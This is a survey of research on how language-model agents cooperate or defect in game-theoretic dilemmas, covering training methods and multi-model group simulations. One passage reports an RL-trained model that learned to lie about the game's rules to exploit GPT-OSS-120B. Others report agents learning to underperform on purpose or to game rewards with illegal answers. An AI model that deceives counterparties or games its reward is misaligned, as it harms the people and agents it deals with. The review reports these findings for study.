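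Reasoning models may cooperate less in one-shot games because they calculate better, since defection always earns more in those games. If so, they should cooperate when cooperation earns more. De Melo and colleagues tested this with a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, sometimes copying a partner's defection even though this lowered their own payoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. Reasoning is not the only difference between the newer and older models, and the newer ones still did better when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so part of the improvement probably comes from other training.

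Calculation cannot be the whole explanation, because a model can work out which move earns the most points without treating points as its goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot dilemmas even with extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in last rounds where GPT-5.2 defected. The Claude models probably worked out which move earned more points.

Training might supply that goal. Developers teach models to reason partly by rewarding them for success on tasks, which could lead a model to treat any score as something to maximise. Li and Shirado suggest a related cause, that some reasoning techniques come from work on poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But they also lowered cooperation without any new training, by having GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps before choosing. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent. However,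 GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one of its plans ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", which could have introduced the goal. None of these studies compared versions of one model from before and after its reward training, which would be a cleaner test.

A third possible explanation, that the prompts told the models to maximise their own points, does not account for the original findings, because Li and Shirado's prompts described the preferable strategy as uncertain and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately stated no goal. Such instructions do make a large difference in other experiments. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which had both cooperated in every round without it. Cooperation rates from studies with different instructions are therefore hard to compare.

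Affonso's comparisons within single models are also evidence against a general effect of reasoning on cooperation. Cooperation rates with and without thinking differed by half a percentage point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of these games were repeated, so defection did not always have the highest payoff. The evidence best fits the view that reasoning helps a model find the move that serves its goal, while training and the prompt largely determine that goal. This would explain why the six models in CoopEval consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, while the reasoning models of de Melo and colleagues readily cooperated with generous partners over 20 rounds.

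Researchers have so far tested the models current in late 2026 mainly in more complex games, where differences in goals are harder to distinguish from differences in skill. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6-Sol in OpenHarvest could reflect greater restraint or better planning.

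## Reinforcement learning of language models in social dilemmas

A company that uses a language model as a buyer or negotiator has an incentive to train it further, using the profit the model makes as the reward. This makes the model a naive learner, though often one that starts with a tendency to cooperate.

Even training that has nothing to do with games can weaken the tendency to cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of seven open-weight models: a base model trained only to predict text, a version also trained to imitate example answers, and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where the models could see the 40 most recent rounds, the base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, the imitation-trained versions 14 per cent and the final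 versions 10 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came before any training on preferences or rewards.

The base figure may exaggerate how cooperative those models were. It barely changed when the researchers cut the benefit of cooperating by more than half, and a model that chose at random would score about 50. But in a game where one volunteer is enough to supply everybody, the base models volunteered 70 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the cost of volunteering, and the final versions only 34 to 46 per cent.

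The trained versions also cooperated less when they could see more of the earlier rounds. Across six games, extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by an average of 1 point in the base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points in the final versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a player who stops cooperating after a defection gives its partners a reason to stop too, and that training may have made models quicker to stop or slower to resume.

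### Three games

None of that training used the games' payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues trained models directly on their own scores in three two-player games, each ten rounds long.

In one game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and the other player 0. Because the game was probably in the models' training data, the prompt left out its name and called the moves A and B.

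In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 apiece to each player, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants to keep. If the claims for one kind of item add up to more than ten, the program divides those items in proportion to the claims.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins without knowing how much the coins are worth to each other. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time. The program reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can respond to a lie.

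Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so that coins are worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob:

| Alice claims | Bob claims | Coins (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 50, 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

If Alice claims everything and Bob does the same, Bob gains 5 and Alice loses 50. Each player holds the winning hand half the time on average, so two players who always leave the coins to whoever holds the winning hand average 50 each per round, while two who always claim everything average (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 each.

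### Ordinary training leads to greed

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each agent played against the latest copy of itself and learned only from its own reward, using a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. Every model family ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started with payoffs above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to claim all of every item, even those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

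The Trust-and-Split result is striking because the temptation is so small relative to the other player's gain. A player gives up 5 to let the other gain 50, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier sections it gives up 1 to let the other gain 2. Even weak reciprocity from a partner would have made restraint worthwhile, but the agents did not learn it.

This result bears on a proposal by Downes and colleagues, who argue that language models make poor stand-ins for people in social simulations because they have never had anything at stake. They want to use mixed-motive settings to shape agents as well as test them, but naive training in those settings would probably produce agents that defect.

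Training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperators that averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 and the greedy agents averaged 50.6. An agent that always claimed ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one would have averaged 25 against a greedy partner. The trained cooperators averaged less, so they presumably sometimes claimed fewer than ten coins even with the winning hand.

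### Training against a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept growing.

The learner did this partly by misstating the rules. With scissors against rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. If the larger model believes this and claims nothing, the learner gets 10 instead of the 5 it would get by plain greed, and the larger model gets 0 instead of 50. In a transcript the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be deceiving it.

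The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, though only in a single run. That run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in model access fees. Neither victim was a frontier model, and they might have detected the lie with more reasoning.

A model trained to negotiate can still exploit newer models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model using its own bargaining gains as the reward. On held-out test deals, it earned more than twice as much as either DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger counterparties that it had not met in training, so this kind of skill does not depend on practice against a particular opponent.

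### Scaling up Advantage Alignment

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which uses both players' advantages to train a selfish agent to reciprocate good and bad treatment. They could not use LOLA because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, and these models have billions.

Advantage Alignment requires an estimate of how much better than expected each player did from each round onwards. With small networks, a second network is usually trained to predict the expected result, but such networks have been unreliable for language models. The common substitute is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average. This takes too much computation in a game of many rounds, because each prompt contains the whole conversation so far and almost every prompt would need its own samples.

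The researchers instead had the agents play a group of complete games with the same random seed, which fixed the hands or item values. An agent's advantage in a round is its return from that round onwards, minus its average return from the same round onwards in the other games. Suppose an agent's returns from round 3 onwards in four games are 300, 260, 240 and 200. Its advantage in round 3 of the first game is 300 − (260 + 240 + 200)/3, or about 67. A run of winning hands raises the return in all four games, so the subtraction removes most of its effect.

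They also kept a pool of earlier versions of the agent and drew the opponent from it in half the games. Storing many versions was cheap because training changed only a small set of weights added to the model. To see what each part contributed, they removed one at a time and trained three runs of each variant. The table gives the average reward per round in self-play:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
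|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouped baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the alignment term, every run turned greedy, even with the pool of earlier opponents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by contrast, adding random fixed strategies to the pool was enough to make ordinary learners cooperate. Earlier versions of an agent that is turning greedy vary much less than random strategies do, which may be why they did not help. Neither study trained a language model against a pool that included random strategies.

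The agents turn greedy if the alignment term is too weak. If it is too strong, they can learn to do badly on purpose, because the term also rewards an agent with a poor record for hurting its co-player.

### Results against cooperators, defectors and new learners

The main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters from eight random seeds. This table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent in each row:

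| | Greedy agent | Shared-reward agent | Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Shared-reward agent | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

A developer who uses Advantage Alignment instead of greedy training gets an agent that earns 1.3 less if the rival's agent is greedy, but 11.6 more if the rival also used Advantage Alignment. Between these two options, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if the rival has at least a one in ten chance of using it too. Greedy training by both developers is still an equilibrium, so the choice resembles a stag hunt in which choosing Advantage Alignment carries very little risk. Agents trained this way did, however, exploit unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

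Results were similar in Split No-Comm. Advantage Alignment agents earned 109.8 each in self-play, about 86 per cent of the maximum, whereas greedy agents earned 82.5. Advantage Alignment agents lost slightly to defectors, 82.0 to 86.5, while unconditional cooperators lost 68.3 to 141.7. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

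Piche and colleagues then repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new selfish agents against them in Trust-and-Split. The new agents could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best response they could find. Another kind of search might still find a weakness, since LOLA also looked safe until a genetic algorithm found a way to exploit it.

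Training was not fully reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds learned to play greedily, which lowered the self-play average. If those two earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. This may be because they had not tuned the settings for Olmo, but the positive results so far come only from Qwen, and only from two-player games.

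The method requires access to the co-player's rewards during training. This is not a problem in self-play, where one developer owns both agents, and the trained agent uses only the information any player would have. The requirement would be an obstacle to training against another company's agent, whose rewards may be secret.

### Shaping a co-player that is still learning

If a model keeps learning from its interactions, other agents can also influence what it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the model-free shaping methods of Lu, Khan and their colleagues to language models. One of these methods, Shaper, uses a recurrent memory that has no direct equivalent in language models, so they put the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes in the prompt instead.

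Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each replied with a single letter. They played five 20-round games in a row. The naive learner updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five. In a control experiment, giving an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes as well did not help it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners ended with 1.00 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10, so the learner was cooperating in nearly every round while the shaper defected. In Chicken, the shaper drove straight and scored 2.98, while the learner swerved and scored 1.01.

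A shaper that has to keep cooperation worthwhile for its partner could not earn as much as 3.96, and the learner could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting. It probably failed to do so because it learned slowly. For the simple policy-gradient learner described earlier, the push towards defection is about 25 times weaker when it cooperates 99 per cent of the time than when it cooperates half the time. A learner that almost never defects also gets little evidence of what defecting would earn. Garcia Segura and colleagues scored the agents after training had stopped, so the result may be a temporary stage that would have ended with more training.

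Starting out more cooperative made learners slightly easier to exploit. Learners that initially cooperated about three quarters of the time ended up earning 0.01 per round, compared with 0.07 for those that initially cooperated about one quarter of the time. The shapers also stopped cooperating sooner with the more cooperative learners.

The same method can lead a co-player to a better outcome when the shaper's own rewards favor it. In a stag hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, with an average reward of 1.30 per player. Every pair with a shaper settled on stag, and both players earned 3.96. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the researchers raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, the learner learned to cooperate and earned 2.86, nearly three times what it earned without a shaper.

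When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated and the learner defected at equilibrium. With these payoffs, cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the learner does, so the shaper has no incentive to punish defection.

### Moral rewards

Rewards can also encode a moral rule. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) fine-tuned a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on two ethical traditions. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, based on duties rather than results, penalises the agent for defecting against a co-player that has just cooperated.

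The two rewards should lead to different kinds of cooperation. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation even against a constant defector, which leaves the agent as exploitable as the shared-reward agents in Trust-and-Split. The deontological reward penalises defection only after the co-player has cooperated. If a developer adds a penalty larger than 1 to the agent's own payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier sections, the agent's better move is to cooperate after the co-player cooperates and defect after it defects, which is close to tit-for-tat. The developer needs to observe only the co-player's moves to apply this penalty, not know its rewards.

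Tennant and colleagues trained the model against tit-for-tat and against another learner. The model learned to defect when its reward was its own payoff. Moral rewards could produce cooperation, and could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the learned behaviour transferred to other games with simple payoff tables.

The transfer may be narrow. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and that the test games closely resembled the training game, which makes it hard to prove that the model learned a general principle. A rule about answering cooperation with defection also requires someone to label which moves are cooperation and which are defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, each player could regard its own favourite as the cooperative choice, so two developers could train on the same rule and still produce agents that clash.

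### What carries over from small networks

Naive learning leads both language models and small networks to defect. Starting with a cooperative language model can delay defection, but did not prevent it in any of the model families that Piche and colleagues tested. The remedies also have broadly similar effects on language models and small networks. Reciprocity protects both from greedy partners, while shared rewards leave both open to exploitation.

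Training is less stable for language models than for small networks built for a game. Such a network can output only legal moves, whereas a language model can drift into text that the game cannot parse. The failed Advantage Alignment runs often stopped following the required answer format. Some of Garcia Segura and colleagues' shapers learned to give illegal answers because these made their future rewards easier to predict. Piche and colleagues also found that behaviour could depend on the answer format in the prompt, so an agent that reciprocates under its developer's prompt might not do so under a customer's.

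Language also gives agents more ways to exploit a partner. The agents in the Coin Game could only take coins, but the agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B could persuade its partner to give them up. An agent that responds only to the coins its partner claims, and not to its partner's messages, could miss this kind of defection.

Evidence on cross-play is scarcer for language models than for small networks. Duque and colleagues paired agents across seeds, but Piche and colleagues matched each seed only with the same seed of the other methods, and measured self-play by having each agent play itself. Because they did not pair Advantage Alignment agents from different seeds, the self-play score of 41.6 in Trust-and-Split may overstate what two separately trained agents would earn together.

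## Groups that mix models from different developers

The owner of an LLM agent cannot choose which models the agent's co-players run on. Guo and colleagues tested one group of models from five companies, and Tewolde and colleagues found that repeating a game supports cooperation less well when the co-players differ. In the largest experiment on mixed groups so far, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues paired models from five companies in every combination. The game was simple enough to calculate the best move exactly.

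### A shared risk

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game, called the collective-risk dilemma, in 2008 to study how groups respond to the danger of climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

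Whether the target is worth reaching depends on p. If the players pay exactly 120 between them, they keep 20 each on average. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better when

20 > 40(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

The same threshold applies to a single player. If the other five contribute 20 each, the sixth can also contribute 20 and keep 20, or contribute nothing and expect 40(1 − p). Equal shares are thus a Nash equilibrium only when p is at least 1/2. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium whenever p is below 1, because no player can raise 120 units alone. When p is above 1/2, the game resembles a stag hunt with an added bargaining problem over how much each player contributes. At p = 0.9, for example, three players could contribute 30 each and the other three 10 each. Those contributing 30 would still keep 10, while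 they could expect only 4 by contributing nothing.

When p is below 1/2, players who care only about their average payoff should pay nothing. A very cautious player might still pay to avoid a small chance of losing everything. But caution can't explain paying when p is 0, or once the pool has reached the target or can no longer reach it. In those cases a payment lowers the player's payoff and helps nobody.

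Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, the kind of models a company might run in large numbers. The Qwen and Grok versions did not reason before answering. The models played 3,950 games: 550 in self-play at eleven levels of risk, 900 in self-play with altered prompts or settings, 1,000 with scripted partners and 1,500 in mixed pairs.

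### The same payment at every level of risk

In self-play, every model except Grok paid about a fair share at every positive level of risk. Their average payments differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below 1/2 and risks above it. People respond to the risk much more. In Milinski's experiment, which had the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk at all:

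| | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels, across which the best possible payoff averages 25.5. Gemini and Grok reached the target equally often, but Grok earned a quarter as much because it kept contributing after the target had been met.

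Qwen agents failed in the last round. They typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing, which left the pool at about 108. At 90 per cent risk, a player who had contributed 18 units could then expect to keep 2.2. That player would have kept 20 if everyone had contributed 2 more units, and could have expected to keep 4 if nobody had ever contributed.

Defecting in the last round is the best response in a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, but usually not in this game. If the other five players make their last payment, a player that also pays keeps 20, and one that skips can expect 22(1 − p). Skipping is better only if the risk p is below 1 in 11, and the lowest positive risk in the experiment was 1 in 10. A Qwen agent playing with copies of itself might have expected them to skip too, which would have made its own payment useless. But Qwen skipped just as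 often when its payment was needed as when the others' payments were enough, so it was probably reacting to the round number.

The wording of the prompt might seem to explain why models paid at zero risk. The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's payments. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, so the hints had apparently been holding it to an equal share. Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk either. Payments fell only when Huynh and colleagues added a sentence telling the player that nothing mattered except its own final cash payoff. The table gives the average paid per player:

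| | Neutral wording, zero risk | Selfish goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The standard prompt did not give the player a goal. Claude and Gemini may have paid at zero risk because they treated reaching the target as the user's goal, which would be a reasonable guess. That does not explain why they still paid a full share at 10 per cent risk after being told that only their own cash mattered. Paying nothing would have earned them 36 on average instead of about 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk.

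Lack of understanding explains at most part of this behavior. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified which plan would earn more at a given risk, but then paid about the same amount regardless of the risk. Similarly, GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's moves in Bach or Stravinsky but did not act on the prediction.

### One missed payment in a mixed group

Huynh and colleagues first placed each model with five scripted partners. The target is out of reach if the partners never pay, and they fill the pool by themselves if they always pay 4, the maximum. Paying nothing is the best response in both cases, but an agent needs a few rounds to find out what its partners are like, so a fairer test is how much it pays after the outcome is certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT paid about 1 unit or less from that point on. Qwen wasted 12.1 units with the partners that never paid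 and 8.1 with those that always paid 4, while Grok wasted 11.1 and 16.2 respectively. Over the whole game, Qwen paid more with the partners that never paid than with those that always paid 4, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

Every model except Grok adjusted its payments mainly to the type of partner, which accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation. The level of risk accounted for at most 5 per cent, whereas it would account for half if an agent always chose the best response.

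Each mixed group had six players, with one to five running one model and the rest running a second. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The target was 120 units, so if five players contributed exactly 20 each and the sixth stopped at 18, the group fell 2 units short. When the last round began with the pool short by one round's fair share from each player, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini in 0.1 per cent.

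Claude groups coped better with a Qwen player because each Claude player contributed slightly more than its share. Five players who contribute 21 units each and one who contributes 18 raise 123. The extra unit is wasted in self-play, where it makes Claude look less efficient than Gemini, but it gives mixed groups a safety margin. A single Grok player, which contributed far more than its share, was usually enough to bring five Qwen players to the target.

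Grok earned less than every model it played with because it contributed more. Everyone in a group shares the same pool and faces the same catastrophe, so a player who contributes less always has higher expected earnings. Most of the other models contributed less as the number of Grok players in the group rose, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units in a group with five Grok players.

Huynh and colleagues calculated that 92 per cent of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded if Qwen had played 2 instead of 0 in the last round and all other moves had stayed the same. However, how often Qwen played 0 in the last round varied widely with the wording of the prompt, so the same two models might succeed together under another company's instructions.

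### Which model spreads

Owners may switch to whichever model seems to earn the most. To simulate this, Huynh and colleagues had agents compare payoffs in pairs. An agent copies the other's model with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other agent's expected payoff minus its own. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half, and a lead of 5 units makes copying almost certain.

Which model spread most depended on the size of the population. In a population of six agents that always played together, Qwen spread most. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, Gemini spread most at 50 and 90 per cent risk, and Qwen did at 10 per cent.

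A simplified example at 90 per cent risk shows why. Suppose Gemini agents always pay 20 units and Qwen agents always pay 18, so that any group with a Qwen agent in it misses the target. In such a group, a Gemini agent can expect 2 units and a Qwen agent 2.2. If these six agents are the entire population, Qwen does better than Gemini, even though its underpayment reduced every player's expected payoff by about 18 units.

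In a population of one Qwen agent and 29 Gemini agents, the Qwen agent can still expect only 2.2, because it spoils every group it joins. A Gemini agent shares a group with it in 5 games out of 29 and earns 20 in the rest, for an average of 16.9. An owner who compares the two will choose Gemini. Even with only seven agents in the population, a Gemini agent would average more than the Qwen agent, 5.0 to 2.2. In the full simulation, the change came at seven or eight agents.

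Gemini has no such lead while it is rare, because in this example it needs five others like it to reach the target. The simulated winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the five models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would win a real market. The effect of population size is the more general result, and it would not appear in replicator dynamics, which assumes a very large population. The effect was also harmful in the six-agent population. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games after selection, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random.

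### Strategies that models write in advance

Instead of choosing each move as it plays, an LLM agent can write a complete strategy before the game, which its owner can then inspect. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a way to test such strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model writes aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in words, then translates them into code. The programs play one another in a simulated population of 12 agents. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent, until all 12 share one attitude. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive strategies took over less often than their starting numbers would suggest.

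Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models from three companies, using 25 strategies per attitude and 500 simulated populations per condition. Strategies competed only with others by the same model, so the study compares the companies' models but does not mix them. The table gives the share of populations that became entirely aggressive under the plainest prompt. A third of the agents start out aggressive in the first column, and two thirds in the second.

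| | Equal start | Aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older) | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4o (older) | 14% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that a model's provider predicted the outcome better than its generation did. Across all prompts and conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive populations, up to 77 per cent aggressive, and GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative. The two Claude models had almost identical results from an equal start. Zúñiga Bolívar cites in support the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), who also found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative.

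The evidence that the provider explains the differences is weaker than this suggests. In the table, OpenAI's two models differ from each other at least as much as any two of the newer models do. Google's two models differ by 12 points from an equal start, the largest gap between any two of the newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that each model translated its own strategies into code, so a difference in coding skill could look like a difference in attitude.

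Other changes had effects as large as a change of provider. When the model criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones became more effective. In runs where the attitudes started out equal, this raised the share of aggressive outcomes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2 to 23 per cent. Reversing one move in ten at random also made aggressive outcomes more common in these runs, for every model and prompt.

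A follow-up in August, *Not a Monolith* (2026), removed the coding problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar tested one model from each of four Chinese companies. From an equal start, aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of populations for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average over the four models was 5 per cent, the same as for the four American models in the earlier study, so a model's country of origin seems to matter little. It is harder to tell whether the company matters, because with only one model from each, a difference between companies could equally be a difference between individual models.

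The model that translated the written plans into code also affected the results. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 6 of the 12 combinations of company and prompt when GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code, and in 9 of 12 when a DeepSeek model did. Two agents with the same written plan may therefore behave differently because different models wrote their code.

### Groups of up to hundreds

A strategy like tit-for-tat works between two players because each can punish the other directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., February 2026) examined larger groups whose members saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games. The models were instructed to serve the group in half of these strategies and the individual player in the other half.

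They first tested each model's strategies with one another, in groups of 4 to 256. A larger share of selfish strategies lowered total payoffs for every model, but the models did poorly in different games. In a public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when all the strategies were selfish, whereas GPT's groups with selfish majorities came close to the worst possible result. Gemini did poorly in a game with a shared resource that grows back, where its groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was group-minded.

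The models then interacted in a simulated population of 512 users over 2,000 generations. Each user had one of the three models and one of the two instructions, and tended to copy both from users who earned more. The table gives the results near the end of the simulation, with welfare scaled from 0 (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100 (the highest).

| | Groups of 4: selfish users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: selfish users | Groups of 64: welfare |
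|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 65 | 89% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57 | 91% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 44% | 91 | 81% | 15 |

Payoffs explain part of the difference between small and large groups. In this public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players. A player who gives 1 unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

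Willis and colleagues also point to competition between groups. If half the users are group-minded, a random group of 4 contains no selfish user one time in sixteen. Members of such groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 almost never lacks a selfish user, so group-minded users almost always share a group with selfish users who earn more.

In this collective-risk game, unlike that of Huynh and colleagues, contributions from half the group are enough to prevent the disaster in each round. Group-minded strategies contributed too often, so a selfish player could hold back without endangering the result. As with Grok's overpayment, contributing more than the group needed mainly benefited those who gave less.

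GPT-5.4 Mini behaved very differently in these two bodies of work. Its populations were the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's Prisoner's Dilemma, but in groups of 64, its selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. The instructions differed as well as the games, but a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that group size can also change behaviour in ways that are hard to extrapolate, with interaction overturning models' individual preferences.

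Real users may be slower to abandon cooperation than the simulated ones, who had no loyalty to a product and could switch freely. Reputations or communication might also have helped the cooperators, but the agents had neither.

### Advice passed between generations

Agents can also pass on strategies by describing them to their successors. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with 12 agents all running the same model. In each round, a donor could give away part of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors saw how generous the recipient had recently been. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

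Over ten generations, donations grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not grow reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and shrank among GPT-4o agents. These models are now old, and the ranking has not held up, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study. The influence of the first generation's behaviour may be the more lasting finding. Cooperation developed in the three Claude runs where first-generation donations averaged 50 to 54 per cent of a donor's resources, but not in the two that began at 44 and 47 per cent. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but small initial differences seem to have grown over the generations.

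Donations may have grown because of how the models rewrote strategies, rather than because generous strategies earned more and survived. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so each model may have shifted strategies in a consistent direction. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of selection. To help separate them, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition, in which strategies pass from agent to agent without selection.

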